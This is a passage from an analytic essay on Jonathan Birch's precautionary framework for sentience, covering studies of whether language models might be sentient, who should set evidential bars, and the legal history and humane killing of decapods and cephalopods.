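Unlike a hermit crab, the models did not have to combine different kinds of sensory information, because they received everything as text. The crab also has a nervous system, which may resemble ours in some relevant way, and researchers know much less about what goes on inside a language model. Keeling and colleagues think the switches suggest that some models represent how strongly pains and pleasures of different intensities motivate people. A model might use that representation only to imitate human choices, or the representation might itself motivate the model, though even then the model might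 feel nothing. Keeling and colleagues hope that studying the models' internal workings will help decide between these possibilities.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that their results meet neither of Birch's conditions for a sentience candidate, but they think the results strengthen the case for calling language models investigation priorities. They also think it would be reckless to completely dismiss the idea that such models are or could become sentient.

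The models are clearly not sentience candidates on this evidence, but it gives real though modest support for investigating them. A model that had merely absorbed how people write about pain might well play the game in the same way, so a switch in its play does little to raise the probability of sentience. The switch is more useful for giving researchers something specific to look for inside a model. The nine models also behaved very differently from one another, so newer ones may not play as these did.

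### Research since the game

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) studied whether models believe they are sentient. They asked more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience of models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The models said that people are conscious but consistently denied being conscious themselves.

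Kaiser and Enderby tested whether the denials were honest using classifiers, programs trained to detect a model's underlying beliefs from its internal activity. Three kinds of classifier gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful, which makes it harder to argue that the models are concealing feelings they know about. But an honest denial can be mistaken. Birch noted in 2024 that AI companies were explicitly instructing their models to describe themselves as non-sentient, and training might similarly lead a model to believe that it is.

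Companies and researchers treat AI systems as investigation priorities when they fund or carry out this kind of research, whether or not they use the term. Google employees led the study of the points game, and two of them, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, have since published a book on whether AI systems could have welfare. Anthropic has started a research programme on AI welfare. Mikeda gives this programme and the documentation of design decisions as examples of what developers of basic language models owe under her scheme. By early 2026, several research training programmes were also offering fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. A company can support such research without accepting that its models are sentience candidates.

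In 2025 Birch set out a position he calls centrism about AI consciousness. He expects millions of users to attribute human-like consciousness to AI companions that are only playing a role, but he also thinks AI might achieve some form of consciousness. Efforts to address one problem can worsen the other, because warning users about role-play can make conscious AI sound impossible, and looking for conscious AI can encourage users to believe they have found it. He therefore wants researchers to work on preventing users' mistakes while also developing better tests for consciousness, which he thinks will take a long time.

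Birch expects any consciousness in AI to be profoundly alien. That would make precautions even harder to design, because what hurts people and animals would be a poor guide to what hurts a machine.

### The view that AI cannot be sentient

Marino's *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient* rejects the possibility of AI sentience. She argues that sentience evolved to help organisms move around while avoiding harm and finding benefits. On her view, AI systems, even robots, are not embodied in the relevant sense and do not need sentience. She also holds that computations and feelings are different kinds of thing, and that computations cannot produce feelings. If she is right, no AI system belongs in either category, however capable it becomes. She warns, as Birch does, that machines designed to exploit our habit of seeing minds everywhere may fool us.

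Birch's imaginary fruit-fly agents raise a difficulty for the evolutionary part of Marino's argument. Their bodies and surroundings would be virtual, but they would have evolved to meet the need she describes, which is to move through an environment while avoiding injury. She could still insist that no computation produces feelings. But nobody can explain how neurons produce feelings either, and we do not conclude that brains feel nothing. Her claim may be true, but to take language models off the list of investigation priorities, she would need to show that it is secure enough for researchers to stop looking. Many consciousness researchers still regard computational functionalism as a serious possibility.

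## Who sets the bar

Birch would have scientific experts judge whether a being is a sentience candidate. If they say it is, a panel of ordinary citizens would decide which precautions are proportionate, with experts available to answer questions. Elected representatives, who alone make law, could then adopt, change or reject the panel's recommendations.

Birch doesn't want experts to choose the precautions, because the choice involves weighing very different things. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, has called for a moratorium on AI research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. A moratorium might spare a new kind of being terrible suffering, but it might also cost people large economic gains, and we can't measure how much of one is worth how much of the other. Birch uses the phrase "tyranny of expert values" for what results when experts settle such a question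 by their own values without democratic scrutiny of those values.

Birch's main example is the closure of British schools in March 2020. Epidemiologists told the government that a strategy including closures was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Children were at very low risk from the virus, and the closures harmed them. The advisers had implicitly judged that this harm mattered less than hospitals running out of intensive care beds. Birch objects that a few scientists had to make this trade-off for the whole of society, and did so inside their scientific advice, where the public could not easily see it. He does not claim that their judgment was wrong.

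He thinks adding ethicists to the advisers would not solve this. Ethicists can explain how values conflict, but they have no special knowledge of how much weight each value deserves. He also rejects some colleagues' proposal to compare policies in a common unit, the well-being adjusted life-year. Deciding what counts as well-being is already a value judgement, and nobody knows how to compare a year of a dog's life with a year of a person's.

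### Citizens' panels

Birch had doubts about citizens' panels until he answered panel members' questions in dialogues on genome editing that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics ran in 2021 and 2022. He had worried about "expertise laundering", in which experts give the public their opinions and get them back as the will of the people. But the panel members deferred to the experts only on the science and often disagreed with them about values. They saw, for instance, that making farm animals resistant to disease could help entrench intensive farming.

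Birch proposes panels of at least 150 people, selected at random to resemble the population. They would hear evidence together, deliberate in groups of 10 to 25, and then vote. They could also bring in new members to speak for those who can't take part, such as relatives of unresponsive patients or representatives of animals. In a debate about killing crabs, experts would estimate how much each stunning method reduces the risk of suffering, and say how confident they were. The citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable and whether they could justify the cost to the people who would pay it.

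Birch does not leave these questions entirely to elected politicians because election campaigns rarely address them, and crabs and AI systems cannot vote. Referendums are too cumbersome to repeat whenever new evidence appears. He would still hold one if a panel's recommendation contradicted a central policy of the elected government, for example if the panel recommended a moratorium on AI to a government elected on a promise to invest in AI.

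The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel have not heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion, so if they are expected to accept its verdict, they must defer without understanding the reasons for it. She imagines a panel that becomes convinced that the law should mandate veganism. Birch agrees that nobody should defer to a panel on that, but says his panels would have a narrower task, which starts from a widely shared view that some precautions may be due. This is a good answer when the panel is considering how to stun crabs. It is less convincing when the only adequate precaution is to end an activity, because the panel would then be deciding whether the activity should continue.

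### The value judgement left with experts

Birch doesn't have citizens' panels decide which beings are sentience candidates, because they would then have to settle scientific disputes. But he calls this a "mixed" judgement, since deciding that a possibility would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a matter of values. That judgement seems very similar to the kind he did not want epidemiologists to make for everyone else.

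Who sets the bar matters most when the experts leave something out. A citizens' panel can still conclude that no precaution is worthwhile if the experts are too generous, but if they are too strict, no citizens' panel meets, so nobody outside the expert group has an occasion to challenge them. Two expert panels could agree about every experiment on insects and still disagree about whether to include beetles, because one was more worried about overlooking suffering and the other about imposing pointless rules.

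Values also affect the science before anyone classifies an animal. In *Sentience and society*, Wandrey and Halina argue that Birch's framework does not take enough account of non-epistemic (moral, social and political) values in science, and they discuss ways of managing those values democratically. For example, a significance threshold strict enough that Robert Elwood's hermit crab results would fail it makes researchers less likely to credit crabs with a trade-off they don't make, but more likely to miss one they do. Choosing between these errors is partly a moral matter, but scientists usually follow their field's convention.

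Birch could reply that his argument about tyranny concerns conflicts of value, and that there is no serious conflict here. He thinks every reasonable ethical outlook includes a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, and that this duty rules out disregarding a realistic possibility of it. But people can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the evidence on beetles is too thin to act on. *Defending and refining the Birch et al 2021 precautionary framework* similarly points out that nearly everyone agrees we should avoid excessive risks, but that what this requires depends on what counts as excessive.

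Relying on consensus may also favour weak standards of protection. Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, worries that trying to satisfy very different ethical outlooks will leave animals with minimal protection. Consensus could likewise produce an evidential bar that excludes too many animals. Birch acknowledges that Jains, for instance, may think his candidate category too narrow, but he leaves any further precautions to their personal morality.

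Another reply is that little depends on the label, since candidature only starts a discussion. Birch would also require companies to obtain a licence before farming investigation priorities that no welfare rules yet cover, so animals that fall short of candidature would still have some protection. This makes the line between the two categories less important, but it does not help bivalves, which he puts in neither. The label may also have more influence in practice than he intends, as his team's review did among campaigners.

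The experts could at least publish their value judgement separately from the evidence. The 2021 review partly did this by rating every criterion for every group, so a reader who thinks the team's standard was too low can apply a stricter one. Governments could also ask several expert panels with different theoretical leanings to classify the same animals. If the panels agreed, it would be less likely that one group's values had decided the result. If they disagreed, someone would have to choose a rule for combining their verdicts, which is another value judgement. Accepting an animal whenever any panel did would be cautious, while requiring a majority would avoid more false positives.

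A better solution would be to let citizens set the bar and have experts apply it. A citizens' panel could look at the evidence on a few animals, perhaps a crab, a shark and a beetle, and decide which ones people ought to take seriously. Experts would then judge whether the evidence on a new animal was comparably strong. They would still have some discretion, because evidence about spiders will never match evidence about crabs exactly. But this would fit Birch's argument better than his own arrangement does, since he already trusts citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable.

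### Who has the power now

In the United Kingdom, ministers decide which further animals to propose for protection. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 allows the Secretary of State to extend it to other invertebrates by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Act sets no evidential bar for doing this. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it an offence in England and Wales to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, contains a similar power, but ministers must be satisfied, "on the basis of scientific evidence", that the animals are capable of experiencing pain or suffering. Read literally, this requires more than a realistic possibility that they are. Neither power extends to AI systems, so protecting them would require new legislation.

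The 2022 Act also created the Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether ministers have paid due regard to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals the Act already covers, such as crabs. It has no formal power to extend the Act to other animals, such as spiders. The Secretary of State appoints the committee's members and must respond to each report in Parliament within three months, but does not have to follow its recommendations.

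The European Union separates advice from decisions more clearly. The European Food Safety Authority's panel on animal health and welfare gives scientific opinions, usually at the European Commission's request. The European Parliament and member states can also request opinions, and the authority can act on its own initiative. The EU's political institutions then decide what the law should say. In 2005 the panel recommended protecting both cephalopods and decapods used in experiments, but the directive that followed in 2010 covered cephalopods and not decapods.

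New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 covers vertebrates, octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and crayfish. It does not list prawns, but the government can add any other kind of animal by Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers make through the Governor-General. The National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee advises the responsible minister on animal welfare, including proposed legislation and research needs, but cannot make such an order.

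All these arrangements leave the final decision with politicians, as Birch wants. None of them requires a citizens' panel, so if a minister rejects expert advice, the public may never learn whether she doubted the evidence or thought protection too expensive.

### Choosing the animals and the experts

Whoever commissions a review also decides which animals it can help. Defra asked Birch's team only about cephalopods and decapods, so good evidence about bees would have made no difference to its recommendations. We therefore can't infer from the absence of insects from the Act how they would have fared in the review. By never asking about an animal, a department could leave it unprotected for years without disputing any evidence.

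Birch describes a similar problem with the options put to citizens. Experts drew up the shortlists for Climate Assembly UK, and as far as he can tell they left out the Green Party's radical plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 per tonne by 2030. Ninety-nine per cent of the assembly supported forests and better forest management, but nobody asked members to choose between the Conservatives' plan to plant 30 million trees a year and Labour's to plant 100 million.

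His remedy is to publish the options well before a panel meets and let outside groups force it to consider any feasible option the experts omitted. Governments could set the scope of a sentience review the same way. They could publish the proposed list of animals and add others if outsiders showed that human activity affected them and that there was relevant evidence to review. This would make reviews slower and more expensive.

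The choice of experts can also affect the result. A panel has to decide what counts as evidence before it can classify anything, and a panel of biopsychists might decide differently from Birch, so Lakhany's objection to Birch's claim of neutrality applies here. Whoever writes the panel's instructions has to take a side, and should say so instead of presenting the experts as neutral between theories.

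### Whose attitude to risk counts

People who accept the dangers of driving are mostly accepting risks to themselves and other people, but when a citizens' panel accepts a risk to crabs, the crabs bear it. Birch recognises this difference but still wants the panel's attitudes to decide what is acceptable, because he thinks democratic societies should resolve moral conflicts democratically.

In *The varieties of precaution*, Żuradzki (2026) asks Birch to be clearer about what kind of caution he recommends. Żuradzki wants a justification specific to each area for treating a failure to recognise sentience as the worse error. For example, the case for caution may be weaker for research on human brain tissue, which may have medical benefits, than for boiling crabs. He also wants Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion, because they can support different policies.

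*The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares projects to help people, chickens and shrimps. If we maximise expected benefit, helping shrimps ranks well above helping people, because shrimps' enormous numbers make up for their lower probability of sentience. Helping shrimps also comes first if we most want to avoid the worst outcome, in which they are sentient and we have left vast numbers of them to suffer. But if we most want to avoid spending money that achieves nothing, helping people comes first, because money spent on shrimps is wasted if they feel nothing. Someone who dislikes relying on uncertain probabilities might instead help species whose sentience is better established, or pay for more research on invertebrates.

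A citizens' panel told only to err on the side of caution could defend opposite decisions about shrimps, because its members would first have to decide whether they feared neglecting suffering more than wasting resources. Experts face the same choice when they decide whether the evidence on an animal is too strong to ignore, and Birch's procedure gives the public no say in how they make it.

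## How animals have moved from open question to legal protection

Legislatures have protected new groups of animals several times without first agreeing on how much evidence to require. Fish, octopuses and crabs have all gained some protection this way, but not in the order in which researchers produced evidence about them. New Zealand protected crabs before anyone had run an experiment designed to test whether they feel pain, while the UK protected them more than a decade after such experiments began. Gaining legal protection is therefore different from becoming a sentience candidate, since a legislature may protect an animal for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

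### Vertebrates and one octopus

The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 regulates experiments that may cause a protected animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. Researchers need a personal licence and a licence for each project, and the harm to the animals must be weighed against the expected benefits. At first the Act protected only vertebrates. Mammals, birds and reptiles now gain protection two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation, and other vertebrates gain it once they can feed independently.

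British law distinguished between animals with and without backbones, so it protected fish without requiring any test of whether they were sentient. It had protected fish in laboratories for seventeen years by 2003, when Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues were still investigating whether fish have nociceptors.

In 1993 the government extended the Act to its first invertebrate, the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*. Powell, Agnalt and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for implementing regulation of decapods in science*, give this as an example of illogical regulation because the curled octopus, which they describe as more prevalent, remained unprotected. Researchers could experiment on curled octopuses without a licence and without reporting how many they used.

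The extension came two years after the Institute of Medical Ethics working party published its criteria for judging whether an animal feels pain. The timing suggests that the criteria had some influence, but they can't explain why the government chose a single species. The criteria include higher brain centres and learning, and there is no obvious reason to think the two octopus species differ much in either.

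### How decapods missed the 2010 directive

The EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments covered cephalopods but left out decapods, although the European Food Safety Authority's animal welfare panel had in 2005 recommended protecting both. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio, 2021) reports that UK Bioscience, a group from the British research sector, had challenged the recommendation on decapods for lack of reliable evidence of pain. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood, 2025), the outcome was also influenced by a 2009 response from the UK Parliament, which supported including cephalopods but called the evidence on decapods inconclusive.

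The panel's evidence on decapods had a serious weakness because it included results from opiate experiments on crabs that Stuart Barr and Robert Elwood later failed to confirm. Elwood dates the first experiment designed to test whether decapods might feel pain to 2008, three years after the panel made its recommendation.

In that experiment, Barr, Elwood and their colleagues brushed one antenna of each glass prawn with acetic acid or caustic soda. The prawns groomed the antenna and rubbed it against the side of the tank, but did so less if the researchers had first numbed it with benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. In 2010 Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes reported that three other species, including a penaeid shrimp, did not respond this way to acid or caustic soda. Elwood objects that they used only 17 to 24 animals per analysis, compared with 144 in the earlier study, and that their design could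 not test the effect of an anaesthetic. He is defending his own work, but the difference in sample size is large. He also counts six studies that have now found responses to noxious chemicals in decapods.

Someone who wanted conclusive evidence before protecting an animal could reasonably have left out decapods in 2010, but should also have hesitated over octopuses, because Robyn Crook did not publish her experiment with acid and painkillers until 2021.

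The directive also protected cephalopods before much guidance existed on their care. Powell and colleagues note that it contains no specific advice on housing or killing them. When the UK brought the directive into its own law in 2013, extending protection from one octopus species to all cephalopods, specialists had to quickly circulate what was known about their care. Birch's definition of a sentience candidate requires enough evidence to design precautions, but the directive required laboratories to take precautions that researchers were still working out.

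The directive left decapods worse off than if it had ignored them, because it requires researchers to choose the animals with the lowest capacity for pain and suffering. Passantino and colleagues point out that this makes unprotected decapods an ethically preferred substitute for fish or mice, and that replacing fish with crabs reduces the number of protected animals a laboratory uses. The rule therefore encourages experiments on crabs that would hurt them if they can feel pain.

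### Countries that protected decapods earlier

New Zealand's 1999 Animal Welfare Act came nine years before the glass prawn experiment. It covers crabs, lobsters and crayfish past the larval stage. Switzerland followed in 2008 with rules on how people keep, transport and kill decapods. Norway's 2009 Animal Welfare Act covers decapods, squid, octopuses and honey bees. It requires people to treat animals well and protect them from the danger of unnecessary stress and strain.

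These countries had some evidence. For example, a 1988 study showed that a crab would hesitate to enter a compartment where it had received a shock, even after a single trial. But the study was about learning and did not discuss pain. Reviewers in the 1980s and 1990s relied mostly on anecdotes and analogies with people, and the experiments that persuaded Birch's team came later.

Norway's animal welfare law covers honey bees, the clearest case of an insect gaining general welfare protection. Birch now counts all adult insects as sentience candidates, partly because of research on bees, but Norway acted before most of that research appeared. It may have helped that people already keep honey bees as livestock. That would also explain why the law excludes bumblebees, although the case for their sentience is at least as strong.

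### The British review and the 2022 Act

The UK got another chance to consider decapods when critics proposed adding them and cephalopods to its animal sentience bill. Defra commissioned Birch's review of more than three hundred studies. Since 2009 researchers had found, among other things, that shore crabs learn after two visits to avoid a shelter where they have received electric shocks.

Among decapods, though, only true crabs reached the team's "strong" grade, while penaeid shrimps met just one of its eight criteria with high or very high confidence. The government could therefore either protect all decapods or protect only the better-studied groups and leave penaeid shrimps out until somebody had tested them properly.

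The argument for the narrower option was that the law would then follow the evidence, but it would have been awkward to apply. Elwood notes that the words "shrimp" and "prawn" have no taxonomic meaning, so a buyer or an inspector could not tell from the label whether the law covered an animal. It would also have excluded whiteleg shrimps, one of the three main species of farmed shrimp, and so many of the decapods that people raise and kill.

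Birch's team recommended the broader option to be consistent with how the law treats vertebrates, and the government adopted it in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

The team had also recommended bringing decapods under the 1986 Act on experiments and protecting them in fishing and farming, but the government did not do this. The Sentience Act gave ministers a duty to consider these animals' welfare but placed no new duty on fishers, cooks or scientists.

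After the Act passed, people began to describe the evidence less carefully. In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* said the review had found strong scientific evidence that decapods are sentient. This is accurate for true crabs, but the review team did not rate the evidence that highly for lobsters, let alone for penaeid shrimps. These differences became easy to overlook once the law listed all decapods together.

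### How long each change took

| Animals and setting | Evidence | Protection | What the protection requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in UK research | 2003 (research on nociceptors) | 1986 | Licences, and a weighing of harm against benefit |
| Common octopus in UK research | 1991 (criteria for pain) | 1993 | The same as for fish |
| Crabs, lobsters and crayfish in New Zealand | 2008 (first experiment designed to ask about pain) | 1999 | Compliance with general animal welfare law |
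| Decapods in Switzerland | 2008 (the same experiment) | 2008 | Rules on keeping, transport and slaughter |
| Decapods in Norway | 2008 (the same experiment) | 2009 | Good treatment and protection from unnecessary stress |
| Cephalopods in EU research | 2005 (European review) | 2010 | Rules on supply, housing, procedures and killing |
| Decapods in UK policy-making | 2005 (European review) and 2021 (British review) | 2022 | Ministers must consider their welfare |
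| Decapods in UK research | 2005 and 2021 (the same reviews) | None by June 2026 | Nothing |

The delay between evidence and legal protection depends on which evidence one counts. The 2022 Act came one year after the British review, fourteen years after the glass prawn experiment and seventeen after the European review. The common octopus gained protection two years after the 1991 criteria, but 28 years before Crook's experiment. Campaigners could therefore argue from these figures that law lags far behind science, and industry lobbyists that it moves ahead of the evidence.

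The EU decided to protect cephalopods used in research five years after an official review first recommended it. By 2026, 21 years after the first such recommendation for decapods, British ministers had still not decided to protect those used in research.

### What caused the changes

New experiments contributed to the change in British law in 2022. Without them, Birch's team could not have had very high confidence that crabs protect their injuries flexibly or that drugs change how they respond to harm. But several of the main experiments on crabs were available by 2013, and the law did not change until a bill on sentience was already before Parliament, so the bill determined the timing much more than any single result did. New experiments cannot explain why Britain protected fish in 1986 or why New Zealand protected crabs in 1999.

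Campaigners helped make decapods a political issue. The charity Crustacean Compassion began work in 2016. The RSPCA backed legal protection after holding a conference on sentience in 2019, and the British Veterinary Association declared decapods sentient in 2020. This pressure may explain why Defra asked about crabs but not bees, which had no comparable campaign behind them. It is less clear that campaigns affected the team's conclusions. Campaigners relied on much the same experiments as the scientists, so the influence of the campaigns is hard to separate from that of the evidence.

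Legal convenience best explains how broad the 2022 Act is. The experiments gave some reason to protect crabs but very little to protect penaeid shrimps. The government included the shrimps because it protected the whole order of decapods, and a rule about the order is easier to write and understand than a rule about some of its suborders. Convenience also seems to have mattered when the 1986 Act covered all vertebrates.

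The most important change in Britain was probably in the standard of evidence. In 2009 Parliament treated inconclusive evidence as a reason to leave decapods out. In 2021 Birch's team also considered the evidence inconclusive, but judged it good enough to justify protection. Elwood, whose experiments did as much as anyone's to build the case, still writes that we cannot know whether crustaceans feel pain. If Parliament had kept requiring conclusive evidence, another ten years of experiments would probably not have provided it.

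By 2021, the evidence had improved so much that crabs might have met even a strict standard, but penaeid shrimps would not have. In 2024, Ben Diggles and colleagues still argued that researchers should not use the word "pain" for such animals unless someone can prove sentience unequivocally. Parliament took roughly the same position in 2009. Birch's standard allowed the government to act without first persuading critics who hold this view.

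But a lower standard of evidence was not enough by itself. The government accepted that decapods were sentient for the purposes of the 2022 Act and then left them out of the 1986 Act, although the evidence was the same in both cases. The difference was the burden that protection would impose. The 2022 Act gives ministers something to consider, whereas covering decapods under the 1986 Act would mean licences, inspections and paperwork for laboratories. Governments seem to require less evidence when protection imposes few duties. The 2010 directive fits this pattern, since including decapods would have imposed new duties on laboratories, and a group from the research sector opposed it.

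Cost does not always prevent change, and companies sometimes act before legislators do. Tesco approved electrical stunning for whiteleg shrimps in July 2020, before Birch's team had reported and while the law did not yet cover these animals. According to a statement from around 2021, its supplier Hilton had stunned about 80 per cent of the shrimps since the approval. Whiteleg shrimps are penaeids, for which the evidence of sentience is among the weakest of any decapods.

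### The position in 2026

Decapods are still not protected animals under the 1986 Act. According to the Animal Sentience Committee, this means scientists can carry out painful procedures on them without a licence, an ethical review or any assessment of whether the benefits justify the harm. It also means that no code of practice covers how to house or kill them, and that the people handling them need no particular training. The committee calls such differences between laws scientifically unjustifiable and recommends that the 1986 Act adopt the 2022 Act's definition of an animal.

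Ministers have chosen a slower route. In March 2026, Reynolds told the Home Office's advisers on animal experiments that the department would first endorse welfare standards drawn up by industry, with voluntary reporting (*Regulation of decapods*, 2026). Officials would then address gaps in the guidance before considering a change in the law. When the advisers discussed the plan three days later, one member offered help from their own establishment and suggested that collaboration could shorten the timetable (Animals in Science Committee, *Minutes of the 50th Meeting*, 2026).

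In June the minister Sarah Jones confirmed the plan to Parliament, but she committed the government only to exploring a "clear roadmap" that might one day lead it to consider including decapods, according to Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026). The day before, she had introduced amendments to the 1986 Act in a Commons committee. She described them as technical, and no speaker mentioned decapods, according to Westminster Brief's *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The campaign group PETA complains in *Crabs, Lobsters, and Prawns Are Sentient* that the plan comes far too late and does not go far enough.

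Some of the practical difficulties are real. A whiteleg shrimp releases several hundred thousand embryos at a time, and the young pass through twelve larval stages, so Parliament would have to decide at which stage they become protected. Cephalopods gain protection at hatching and fish when they start feeding independently. Either rule could add enormous numbers of tiny animals to the official statistics, and many would die naturally before anyone could count them. Powell and colleagues point out that this would, at least on paper, work against the aim of reducing the number of animals in research. But these problems concern larvae and give no reason to leave adult crabs unprotected in the meantime.

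Octopuses have strong protection in laboratories, but the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still covers only vertebrates, so it does not protect them in restaurant kitchens. Separate rules apply to killing them.

Protection is just as uneven elsewhere. Thailand and Indonesia protect decapods in research and teaching, and Australia's rules vary by territory. By late 2024, the EU had not acted on its own panel's advice about decapods. In the United States, Lewbart and Zachariah (2023), in *Aquatic and Terrestrial Invertebrate Welfare*, found no federal protection for any invertebrate in research, not even octopuses.

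The UK has not added any further group to its list of sentient animals since 2022. The Zoo Licensing Act 1981 covers insects, and the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 covers some spiders and scorpions, but these laws regulate zoos and the keeping of dangerous animals and do not recognise the animals as sentient. The Animal Sentience Committee notes that discussion of some insects and arachnids is growing, and it recommends a clear process for reviewing new evidence so that several laws could change together.

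Scientists have gone further than legislators. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024 states that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in many invertebrates, including insects, and that it would be irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions affecting those animals. This is very close to Birch's definition of a sentience candidate. By that standard, farmed crickets already deserve some consideration. In Britain, the 2022 Act would have to be amended to cover them, and the history of decapods suggests that this would be easier than adding them to any law that imposes duties on farmers.

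## What is owed to beings in each category

An adult cricket on a farm is a sentience candidate in Birch's scheme, while a mealworm, which farmers kill as a larva, is an investigation priority. Birch derives what people owe to candidates from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he thinks everyone already accepts. He gives no comparable derivation for investigation priorities, although he proposes measures that would protect them.

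### From gratuitous suffering to negligence

Birch counts suffering as gratuitous in two situations. In the first, the suffering comes from an activity that no reasonable ethical outlook could defend, such as torturing an animal for fun, and the only proportionate response is to stop. In the second, at least one reasonable outlook could defend the activity, as with farming, but the people engaged in it do too little to reduce the suffering. If they do enough, any remaining suffering is not gratuitous in this sense, however much of it there is.

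"Enough" is vague, and others have suggested stricter wordings. The philosopher Federico Zuolo proposes that we minimise animal suffering "as much as reasonably possible". Birch objects that people could reasonably stop driving to spare the animals that cars hit, but there is no consensus that they ought to. People can more easily agree on a duty to take proportionate precautions. A utilitarian can derive it from the aim of increasing well-being, a Christian from the stewardship of creation, and a Jain from nonviolence, even if they disagree about how much is enough.

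Birch thinks a cook who doubts that crabs feel anything has the same duty towards them as a colleague who believes they do. In his view, exempting the doubter would plainly be the wrong way to handle uncertainty. Because crabs are sentience candidates, the cook is negligent if he never looks at the evidence, and reckless if he knows of it but refuses to take proportionate steps. Any suffering that results is then gratuitous, even though he never intended it.

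If crabs feel nothing, the cook has caused no suffering, so he has not broken the duty as stated. But under Birch's second principle, it is already reckless or negligent to make decisions that put a sentience candidate at risk without considering what precautions would be proportionate. A driver who shuts her eyes at a crossing is reckless even if nobody is on it. This seems the right way to set up the duty, because we may never find out whether the crabs suffered, and a duty that depended on the answer could not guide anyone.

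The same principle requires people not to leave the matter unresolved indefinitely. Birch suggests four tests for any proposed precaution, which he calls the PARC tests. To pass, a precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we respond to other risks.

Sometimes no precaution is proportionate. Birch says that if researchers found enough evidence to make microscopic dust mites sentience candidates, we might still decide that we could do nothing proportionate for them. But a minister could not satisfy the duty by holding a meeting and rejecting every option, because refusing a proportionate step is reckless. She would need a reason why each option was not proportionate.

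### Boiling crabs and lobsters

Birch considers it proportionate to ban slaughter methods that needlessly risk prolonging and intensifying a sentience candidate's suffering, such as boiling without prior stunning. Hedges, in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong*, cites the London School of Economics review for the claim that a boiled lobster can take more than two minutes to die. A competent person can split a lobster lengthwise in no more than ten seconds, according to the campaigners' letter that UK Human Rights Blog describes. The cut has to run the length of the body because a lobster's nerve centres are spread along it. Crabs have two main nerve centres, so the usual method is to spike both.

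The other alternative is electrical stunning. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* describes a comparison in brown crabs in which electrical stunning worked within a second, while chilling, boiling and gassing did not. In tests on several species, including lobsters and shore crabs, a commercial stunner called Crustastun quickly stopped behaviour and nerve activity. The researchers found no sign of stress in the animals' lactate levels or limb shedding.

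Fregin and Bickmeyer (2016), in *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish*, report less reassuring results. They implanted electrodes in the animals' central nervous systems to see whether signals still passed through. An electric shock caused epilepsy-like seizures, but the nervous system kept responding to outside stimuli during them. The activity declined after several minutes, and then the nervous system began to recover.

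*The efficacy of electrical stunning of New Zealand rock lobster* explains that researchers treat a seizure after an electric shock as incompatible with awareness in mammals, birds and fish. A lobster's nervous system is not centralised in the same way, so researchers can't check this by recording brain waves from outside and instead rely on electrodes in particular nerves. These electrodes can show that a signal is passing, but not that the animal feels anything. Fregin and Bickmeyer's recordings therefore don't establish that stunned lobsters suffer, but they make it unsafe to assume that a lobster having a seizure is insensible.

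The strength and duration of the shock may explain some of the disagreement, since a weak or brief shock may not stun the animal, while a stronger or longer one can kill it. A cook can't tell by looking whether a motionless lobster is unconscious or merely unable to move. The cautious course would be to use a shock that kills, or to destroy the nerve centres immediately after stunning.

Other methods that seem gentle are worse. Fregin and Bickmeyer found that lobsters and crayfish still responded to stimuli in water at or just below freezing, so putting a lobster on ice before killing it does not anaesthetise it. Carbon dioxide blocked nerve signals, but only after the animals had shown discomfort. RSPCA Australia's *What is the most humane way to kill crustaceans for human consumption?* lists gassing as unacceptable, along with boiling without stunning. Fregin and Bickmeyer thought it feasible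 to kill lobsters by warming the water one degree a minute, because all activity in the central nervous system stopped above about 30°C. Few restaurants would accept the twenty minutes this would take starting from 10°C.

These doubts matter more for choosing a method to replace boiling than for deciding whether boiling should stop. A regulator could allow trained people to split lobsters and spike crabs now, and decide which stunners to approve as the tests improve.

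The cost also looks modest. According to the Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), all the major British processors already use electrical equipment to stun or kill crustaceans before cooking, and the main supermarkets have not sold live ones for many years. Most of the cost would fall on fishmongers, restaurants and caterers, and the association has negotiated discounts on stunners for its members. But it complains that Defra settled the main aims of its planned guidance before the work began, and says it has not yet seen the department's cost assessment. Birch wants affected industries represented when governments decide what is proportionate, so the complaint is fair if accurate, but it concerns procedure and doesn't make boiling more defensible.

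British law does not explicitly ban boiling crustaceans alive. Its rules on killing animals forbid avoidable suffering and require anyone who kills an animal to have the knowledge and skill to do it humanely. Local authorities and other inspectors enforce such rules, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). Without guidance, to prosecute a restaurant an inspector would have to persuade a court to accept the campaigners' argument about quicker methods. New Zealand and Switzerland avoid this difficulty by requiring stunning.

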